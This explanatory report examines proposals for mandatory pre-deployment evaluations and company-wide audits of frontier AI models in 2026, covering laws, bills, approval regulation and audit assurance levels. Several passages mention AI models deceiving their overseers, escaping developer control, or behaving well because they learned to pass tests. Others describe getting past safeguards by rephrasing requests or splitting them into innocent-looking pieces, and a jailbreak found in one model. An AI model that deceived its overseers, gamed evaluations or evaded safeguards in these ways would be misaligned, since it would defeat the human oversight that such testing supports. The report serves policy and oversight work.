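# Designing mandatory pre-deployment evaluations and audits of frontier AI models

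## What evaluations and audits are, and who carries them out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of companies train such models. These developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and let a few outsiders test them too. But the developer usually chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Mandatory pre-deployment evaluation would make testing before release a legal duty. Mandatory auditing would cover the company as well as the model, including how the company trains its models, who can stop a release, and whether it keeps its public promises.

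Evaluations and audits became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human direction) attacked business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking skills. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for it, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026).

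Definitions of a frontier model vary. Laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) instead proposes counting any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. It uses capability because capability bears more directly on risk. A practical advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it before training begins.

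### Four kinds of check

The words "evaluation" and "audit" cover at least four different activities, each of which requires a different kind of access to the developer. Journalists and lawmakers often use the two words interchangeably.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. Anthropic's biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, are a typical example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes them in its comparison of twelve developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which a company says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. It also measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered the questions in LAB-Bench, an open biology benchmark.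 Testers want to see the model at its most dangerous, and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers also have to work hard to draw out what the model can do, because a low score may mean only that they prompted it badly. Seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. A related kind of evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people.

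In a *test of safeguards*, the tester takes the version meant for the public, with its filters and refusals in place, and tries to get past them. If the model refuses to help with a toxin, for example, she might rephrase the request or break it into innocent-looking pieces until something gets through or time runs out. The method comes from penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to break into their own computer systems. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found safety problems that the developers dealt with before release. A developer can still release a model that does alarmingly well on the capability evaluation if it believes the safeguards will hold, and the safeguard test is then the main evidence that the model is safe to release.

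*Verification* determines whether a specific claim is true. Suppose a developer states that it used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, which would put it just below a legal threshold of 10^26. To check this, the verifier needs records of which chips ran, for how long and at what load, but doesn't need to test the model.

An *audit* is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. An auditor might read governance records, interview staff, and check how the company divides its computing power between safety and other work. The closest example is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its own model might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor relies heavily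 on what the company provides. They also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist in December 2025. The word "audit" therefore implies much less in AI than in company accounting, where audits follow settled standards and auditors need a licence.

### Where checks can fall in a model's life

The developer of an imaginary model called Heron trains it for several months on many thousands of chips and saves copies along the way. Testers can examine any of those copies, so checks can begin long before Heron is finished. Some developers' frameworks set requirements for this stage. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison set conditions for halting development, though that count predates February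 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its framework.

Next comes internal deployment. The developer's staff start to use Heron to write code and run experiments, perhaps including experiments towards its successor. No customer has seen it and few outsiders know it exists, but it may already have access to the company's own systems. A check could take place before the first internal use. A rule that covers only public release would miss this stage, and would never apply to a model that the company keeps for itself. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on training and internal deployment among ten gaps in British safeguards.

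The developer then gives Heron to a few chosen customers, some of whom may get a version with fewer guardrails because their work requires it. A check at this stage can cover the model, who those customers are, and what they are allowed to do. Limited release also tests the safeguards on a small scale.

General release comes next, and most people use "pre-deployment testing" to mean the testing done in the weeks before it. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions under which the developer would hold back a deployment. This check matters more if the developer publishes Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy them and nobody can recall them. If Heron stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still withdraw it.

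Six weeks later Heron gains a web browser and a longer memory, and the developer swaps one of its filters for a cheaper one. These changes don't make it a new model, but any of them could invalidate the test findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they found that companies frequently update their systems without letting outside testers re-examine them. They want auditors to record the conditions each finding depends on and to treat the finding as lapsed once a condition fails. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the parts that change from day to day.

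### Five jobs that a regime must assign

Suppose half the novices who work with Heron complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, compared with a third of those who work without it. The testers' job ends when they report those two figures. Someone else, or the same people in another role, must have set the standard by deciding how large a gap is too large and what to compare it with. Someone must judge whether Heron's result exceeds that standard, which is seldom obvious from a small trial, and someone must decide whether to release Heron, taking into account safeguards and whatever else the rules allow. Someone must also be able to punish a developer that skips the test or ignores the result.

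Standards currently differ between companies. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is based on the expected harm a model adds to a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. With the same results, Heron could stay under one company's threshold and cross another's.

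Under the voluntary arrangements, the developer writes the standard, does most of the testing, judges the outcome and decides on release. Other industries divide the work. For cars, a US government agency runs the crash tests, publishes the data and sets the national standards. For company accounts, private auditors examine the books while public authorities write and enforce the rules, and Brundage and colleagues want roughly that division for AI. The Commons committee proposes a different division, as the Society for Computers & Law describes in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from UK AISI, would enforce the requirements, with power to delay or prohibit a deployment. "Government testing" can therefore describe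 very different regimes, depending on whether the testing body also has the power to block a deployment.

### Who tests now

Developers do most evaluation themselves, but a small group of private evaluators also tests models. METR introduced the idea of the safety framework in 2023 and is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that most have no more access to a model than an ordinary user does. A few get early or deeper access. The Associated Press (2026) points out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that developers can limit an evaluator's access or dispense with the evaluator altogether. Developers have occasionally tested one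 another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

The US government tests AI models through CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing ones. According to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), all five major American developers were then covered. By that time, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its agreements also cover assessment after release and testing in classified settings.

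Its position has weakened since. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent director. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump ordered federal departments to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By August it had stopped publishing its research, and Congress was asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers expect this link to bring the centre more money and prominence, while critics fear it will lead to unwelcome findings being softened or buried. Because the reports are unpublished, outsiders can hardly tell who is right.

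UK AISI has more money and a strong technical reputation, but it too tests only what developers agree to show it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from 10 Downing Street on 1 December 2026, the British government offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but it did not require them to accept the help.

### What is compulsory in December 2026

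Much of what looks like regulation is still voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary White House commitments on internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight, as TechRadar noted in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026). The federal framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August but had still not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

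Binding law comes from the European Union and a few American states. None of the laws below creates an approval regime, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority has cleared it; such regimes have only been proposed in bills. In September 2026, California also passed two laws on outside auditors. In Congress, the main bill on independent audits is the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner. Like every pending bill, it lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

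| Jurisdiction | Status | What is compulsory, or would be |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Law in force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | AI Act: developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk and reduce the risks they find |
| California | Law in force since 1 January 2026 | SB 53: large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| New York | Law not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act: safety frameworks and incident reports |
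| Illinois | Law enacted by September 2026 | Safety duties for frontier developers, including independent audits |
| United States (federal) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): risk plans, incident reports and independent audits; no federal duty exists now |
| United Kingdom | No law and no government bill | Nothing; a Commons committee asked in November 2026 for a bill in the next session |

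## The case for government approval before release

Under an approval regime, a developer must convince a public authority that a frontier model is safe enough before the public can use it. Many countries regulate new medicines this way. Supporters of this approach for AI include members of Congress from both parties, some think tanks and, with reservations, Anthropic. They argue that competition leads companies to weaken their safety promises, and that a developer will produce good evidence of safety only if someone else can block the release.

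### Why promises wear down

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, finds in its own tests that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Better safeguards would take three months to build, and a rival expects to launch a similar model next month. If Heron's developer waits, it loses customers and revenue, and the public is hardly safer because the rival's model is on sale anyway. The rival faces the same choice. Both companies might prefer that they both wait, but neither gains by waiting alone. A rule that makes both wait removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies it covers.

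Duties to publish don't change this calculation much. A developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. It can also publish the framework, follow it fully and still release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous, if the framework allows the release.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published risk reports instead. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic can use these reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if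 it then decides to proceed. If it proceeds partly because its model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. An independent party reviews the report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the company has heavily redacted the report, but no outside authority can make Anthropic stop.

One company's change of policy can't show that every voluntary promise will change in the same way. But the condition about a competitor's lead closely matches what the competition argument predicts. In June the company asked for a law that would bind everyone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving government the power to "block or deter" releases that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that wants restraint but would lose ground by acting alone would ask for this, and so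 would a large company that expects the rules to burden smaller rivals more. The proposal alone doesn't show which motive the company had.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, makes a simpler case, which is that not every developer can be trusted to work with the government voluntarily. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he grants that good actors will, as he thinks happened after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

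### The suspension of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, as noted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

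Ten days later the government issued an export control directive against Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, in effect cutting off access worldwide. *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, traces the directive to another company, which had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's guardrails) and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic assessment had found Fable 5 riskier than other models. According to Sexton, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but OpenAI received no such order. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a report by the broadcaster CNA. The administration then lifted it without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe.

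The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February after a dispute, which made people suspicious of the directive. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was about the jailbreak or the company. But if even this administration saw a security risk, asked Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, "why are we allowing these entities to put this out without testing?" (Simple News Channel, *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, 2026). His question isn't quite fair, since Sexton's account implies that some evaluation had taken place, but that evaluation had no bearing on the decision.

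Sexton concludes that the US government already has a standing veto over model releases, and that Congress can only choose whether to attach rules to it. He overstates this a little, since developers don't wait for permission to launch and the government acted only after someone happened to call. Still, the episode makes it hard to argue that a government has no control over releases without an approval law. A statute would have required officials to apply a known standard to test results and give reasons, and OpenAI would have faced the same standard as Anthropic. Opponents of approval can cite the same events, because officials who can refuse a release can use that power to punish a company they dislike. Supporters therefore need to design the veto carefully, and several of their proposals limit it.

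### How approval regulation works

People who want an approval regime for AI often call for "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator both requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

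A company developing a new drug first tests it on animals. It then gives the drug to healthy volunteers to look for basic toxicity (Phase I), and to patients to see whether it is safe and whether it works (Phases II and III). The regulator follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then compiles the results and manufacturing data into an enormous dossier, which the regulator uses to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the regulator often orders further trials, collects reports of side effects, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

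Many rules that look similar lack one of the two powers. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report certain test results to the government, but gave no official the power to refuse a release because of a bad result. The June 2026 suspension was a refusal, but it was not based on any required test.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's power over testing and its power to veto a release strengthen each other. Regulators can set detailed rules for how firms test because they need particular results to decide whether to approve a model. The veto also makes firms test more than they otherwise would, because a regulator usually wants more proof than the firm would want for itself.

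Heron illustrates the size of this effect. Its developer might be content to know that fewer than 1 in 100 serious attacks gets past the filters. To establish that with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 test attacks in a row to fail, assuming they resemble real ones. If the regulator insists on fewer than 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 failures in a row. The stricter requirement gives the developer ten times as much evidence without the regulator running any tests itself. The extra tests may also reveal problems that the developer would not have looked for.

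Drug companies also have an incentive to keep a good reputation with the regulator. They make most of their money from new products, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. If anything, this incentive should be stronger for frontier developers, because they release new models far more often than drug companies release drugs, and their older models lose value quickly.

Carpenter and Ezell also cite a study of the medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to carry out further studies. One would expect this if companies complete studies largely because the FDA could otherwise refuse approval, although follow-up studies can stall for other reasons, and companies leave some pre-approval trials unreported too. The finding suggests that an AI regulator shouldn't clear a model on a promise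 to finish the tests later unless the regulator can withdraw the clearance.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because several conditions hold, and that each is hard to meet for frontier AI. They don't conclude that AI should have an approval regime. But they say the conditions could be met later, and they don't regard their analysis as proof that approval is impossible.

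One condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model keeps changing after release, as Heron did, and customers can retrain it on their own data. The business that offers it to the public may not have built it, and may lack the knowledge or access to test it properly. Unlike a failed drug, a model can also be dangerous without being released, because thieves can copy its weights. This raises the question of whether a developer should need approval to begin a large training run.

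Supporters can answer part of this objection by defining the product as the whole system the developer offers, including its tools and filters, and by requiring a new review after any substantial change. That could work while the model stays on the developer's servers, but it does little for models with open weights, because outsiders can change them without the regulator knowing.

The next condition is measurable risk. When the FDA considers a new drug, it knows to look for liver damage, has tests that detect it, and can estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Some possible harms have never happened, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008,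 which didn't include a fall in house prices as severe as the one that came. A model might also behave well because it learned in training to do well on tests. Approval depends more heavily than any other kind of regime on how often tests clear a dangerous model or fail a safe one.

Supporters reply that uncertainty is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can tell whether Heron is safe, its release is delayed, which gives its developer a strong financial reason to pay for better tests. They add that no regulated industry began with a mature science of safety. The history of American drug law supports them up to a point. In 1906 Congress gave the government power only to inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962, and clinical trial methods improved over the same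 period. But much of that improvement came from outside the regulator, especially from cancer research, and the government gained its veto about three decades after the lighter law. Carpenter and Ezell draw the more cautious lesson that regulators may learn what they need to know by enforcing lighter rules before they take on a veto. They also warn that if the worst harms come early, there may be no chance to apply that lesson.

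The burden-of-proof argument works only if the regulator can recognise good evidence, a condition its supporters tend to overlook. A company that doesn't know what would satisfy the regulator can't do much to earn approval, and it may spend its money on lobbying instead of testing.

Regulators must also be able to see what firms do. A company can't easily run a drug trial in secret, because it has to register the drug and work with hospitals, doctors and statisticians. Banks are even more visible. In 2022 American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, and supervisors collect hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. AI developers share much less, keep inconsistent records, and may not write up some of their internal tests. A regulator could see a developer's good results and never learn of the bad ones, or approve one version of a model without knowing that another exists.

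Requiring government approval before release partly solves the problem of developers withholding records, because those that do can't get their models approved. Large training runs are also hard to hide from the companies that supply the chips and datacentres. Neither fact helps much with models that developers keep for their own use, because a rule about release doesn't cover them.

The last condition is that the authorities can enforce the rules. Insurers, pharmacists and the police make it hard to sell an unapproved drug for long. Frontier AI is easy to police while only a few rich companies train it, and Carpenter and Ezell think high costs may keep the number small. But cheaper training methods could bring in many smaller developers, and a company or a state could build its models in a country with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging on this last point,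 because European regulators long demanded less proof than American ones but then moved towards the American standard.

Carpenter and Ezell thought the two greatest obstacles to requiring government approval were enforcement and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk. Events since 2024 make the second look harder. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that Washington can switch off an American company's model worldwide when the company runs it on its own servers. That is good evidence about enforcement against the companies most likely to fall under a first law, but no evidence about foreign developers or published weights.

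### The designs on offer

Five of the designs proposed in 2026 differ widely on who examines the model, who can stop it, and what happens if the government fails to act.

| Design | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | If the government doesn't act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Independent auditors, against a government standard | A regulator | The developer must wait |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The government, since release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release once the review period runs out |
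| Third Way's plan | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Whichever of the two Congress chooses | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | The developer may release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody outside the developer | The developer may release |

In the full version of government approval, the government sets a safety standard, an independent body audits each model against it before release, a regulator can block a model that falls short, and the developer reports incidents after release. The developer would usually argue for release in a safety case, a structured document that explains why the system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step of the argument. A first law might cover only the ten or twelve largest developers and exempt start-ups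 and academics. Most importantly, release requires a finding that the model meets the standard, so a weak safety case means delay even if nobody has proved the model dangerous.

The American AI Security Act is the closest bill to this in Congress. Gottheimer announced it in September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful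 models go public* reports that it could extend this once by another 30.

Gottheimer chose a government agency because he believes private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. An intelligence agency may well know more than anyone else about hacking and foreign weapons programmes, but it is a less obvious choice for judging whether a model deceives its developer or escapes the developer's control. Neither danger appears in published descriptions of the review. An agency that works largely in secret would also struggle to show the public why it had cleared a model.

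If the government doesn't finish its review in time, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but it makes the strength of the law depend on staffing. For example, if the NSA can run two reviews at once and each takes the full 60 days, it can finish about twelve a year. If developers submit twenty new or substantially modified models that year, the NSA must either hurry or let eight be released without a complete review. Developers could make this more likely by submitting several models at once.

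OpenAI's proposal contains the same provision and goes further. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026, Institute for Security and Technology) goes through the company's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law line by line. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, OpenAI would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model, and would remain liable for severe harm.

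Khan likens the result to a well-funded government red team plus a duty to disclose. She thinks disclosure and liability could be enough for most of the risks in the blueprint, but not for the catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. She also objects that the rule on late evaluations makes the duty weakest when CAISI is busiest. The rule could instead give CAISI a limited extension when an evaluation is late. She grants that avoiding a single government censor between a company and its public is a legitimate reason for OpenAI's approach. Publishing the findings would give developers some extra reason to prepare for the test, but the blueprint isn't approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because a developer could fail and still launch.

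Anthropic's position has become more detailed over the year and, arguably, more modest. Its June framework proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and Khan notes that the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted this power to cover biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems, and automated research and development. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that penalties would be a share of global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

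In October Politico obtained details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and CNA carried a summary. Under the draft, developers would test their models, publish findings and submit to periodic independent evaluation. An evaluator that found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The judge could do so only if such a risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Automated research, the fourth area on Amodei's list in June, isn't among these triggers.

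No other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. That clause seems to respond to the events of June. It would close the informal route by which a phone call can lead to a worldwide shutdown, and the government would have to go through a judge to stop a company. But it would also move the burden of proof to the government. Under full approval, a developer that can't show how dangerous its model is has to wait. Under Anthropic's draft, that developer could probably go ahead, because the Commerce Department can't easily prove an imminent risk that nobody has measured. The separate duties to test models and admit evaluators would offset this somewhat, if they are strict enough.

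The draft would also override certain state laws, including some in California. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had said that any such override should be narrow, and that obeying federal rules shouldn't by itself shield a company from liability under state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order restricting a model, even during development, after an auditor reports an imminent catastrophic risk.

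Sexton's criticism of the FRONTIER Act also applies to Anthropic's draft. Both give someone the power to intervene in an emergency, but neither requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. His own plan would require that decision for every frontier model, with continued checks after release. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, so they could repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tools. Any decision to block or release a model would be limited in time and reversible where possible.

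He leaves open who should decide. CAISI could do it, with easier access to classified information, but it would need far more money, and a president could pressure it. The alternative is for the government to license private companies to verify developers' safety claims. These companies might work faster and be harder for the White House to influence. But the developers they judge would pay them, and they could end up approving every model. In favour of government testing, Khan adds that regulators usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, and that the United States has only about five frontier developers.

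### China's checks before launch

China already requires checks before launch, though for rather different purposes. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. These rules apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, whose providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registers of algorithms and models.

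An American approval regime would select models by capability, whereas the Chinese rules select services by their possible influence on the public. A modest chatbot with a large audience may therefore need an assessment in China, while a much more capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory may not. Carvao also emphasises how closely the Chinese system is tied to censorship and state supervision.

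China's experience is evidence that a large country can make developers complete a compulsory step before releasing a model to the public. It provides much less evidence about whether officials can recognise a model that would help someone build a weapon. Carvao also sees it as a warning that a safety review can grow into a general licensing system. He wants Congress to name the models and risks that a review covers, set deadlines, and give developers a right of appeal and protection from political interference.

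## The case for independent audits of the whole company

An approval regime examines one model shortly before its release. Brundage and colleagues think much of the danger lies in the developer's other models, its computing systems and how its managers make decisions. They want independent auditors to examine the whole company repeatedly. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationwide.

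### What a test of one model misses

Suppose testers spend a month on Heron, the imaginary model, and correctly conclude that its safeguards work. They still know less about its developer than they might think. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a company by one part of it an "abstraction error", and they describe several ways an auditor could make it.

The developer has other models besides Heron. It may keep an early copy that never had safety training, a version with fewer guardrails for a government customer, and an internal assistant that can change the company's own code. Any of these could be more dangerous than the public product, and someone who tests only that product would never find out.

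Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, Heron may refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer a dozen innocent-looking questions in separate chats, and a simple program could combine the answers into a plan. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk if strong controls are in place.

Theft is the clearest reason to audit the whole company. A developer can protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring but leave Heron's weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the testers examined. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already lost AI research to thieves, and they think there are likely many similar cases.

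Advocates of whole-company audits want auditors to study the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance together. Information about hardware and governance helps an auditor interpret the other evidence. If a developer can't account for a tenth of its computing power, it may be hiding a training run, or it may not know what its own staff are doing. An auditor who learns that a manager's bonus depended on an early launch will read that manager's safety report with more suspicion.

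This reasoning shows that testing one model can't settle how safe a company is, but not that auditors with wider access would find the hidden problems. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which CAISI and UK AISI found flaws before release, but those flaws were found by testing models. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from an audit requirement. The argument may still be right, but there is hardly any record yet of company-wide audits to test it against.

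### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor can read this information in private and publish a conclusion. Publishing all of it instead would reveal some details that help attackers or competitors, and many of the details need an expert to interpret them.

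The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack; unintended behaviour, from deleting important files to escaping human control; weak information security; and harms from people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. The list covered every case except those that did little harm or didn't involve frontier systems, such as accidents with self-driving cars. The audits would leave out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people hand more work to machines, because these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

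Auditors' access would depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to give. At a minimum, they could question the model as a customer does, with generous rate limits. For more confidence, they would need to examine the model's internals, retrain it, or study a version without safeguards to learn what would happen if the safeguards failed. They would also read incident reports, minutes and decision logs, and interview staff. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about whatever it withheld, as financial auditors may.

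Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues borrow several remedies from company mergers, in which a small team reads a rival's confidential papers in a sealed environment and takes no part in business decisions. Auditors could also work on the company's premises or use monitored laptops. The test questions also need protection, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that hides the tests from the developer and the model from the tester, but only on small systems that no customer used.

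In-depth governance reviews would take place once or twice a year, and a new training run could trigger an extra one. Between reviews, a finding would lapse if something important changed. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But AI developers change their products far more often than airlines do, and nobody has agreed how large a change must be for a finding to lapse.

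### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how thorough an audit was. Without them, readers of a report that a company's safety practices are sound might not know whether the auditor spent three weeks with a chatbot or three years inside the company.

At level 1, or limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on a single system. They query several versions of the model, see its written reasoning, and can turn some safety filters on and off. They also receive an organisation chart, an overview of the safeguards and some written statements from the company, which they largely take at face value. They can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a policy and its supporting documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model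 can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could miss abilities that are hard to elicit, or an entire model that the company didn't mention.

Level 2, moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They see part of the inner workings of several systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and reports of past incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests to find out whether it ran them as described, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also interview staff in different departments to compare the written policy with actual practice. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting. The auditors still have to assume that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

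At level 3, high assurance, the auditors stay for several years and may examine anything. They have full access to the models, including the weights, and follow major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring and detailed accounts of computing power let them rule out hidden training runs above an agreed size. This assurance depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would not rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes are very high.

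Level 4, very high assurance, is for that sceptic. It resembles weapons inspections under an arms control treaty, and could be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several teams with no ties to one another would make unannounced visits, check tamper-evident records and take apart samples of chips to look for interference. Rewards would encourage employees to report hidden computing power. The remaining risks are a method of cheating that no expert has foreseen or an undiscovered flaw in the underlying cryptography.

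Only level 1 was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, and auditors had already tried it in a few pilots. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They estimated early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but both dates assumed heavy investment and were very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

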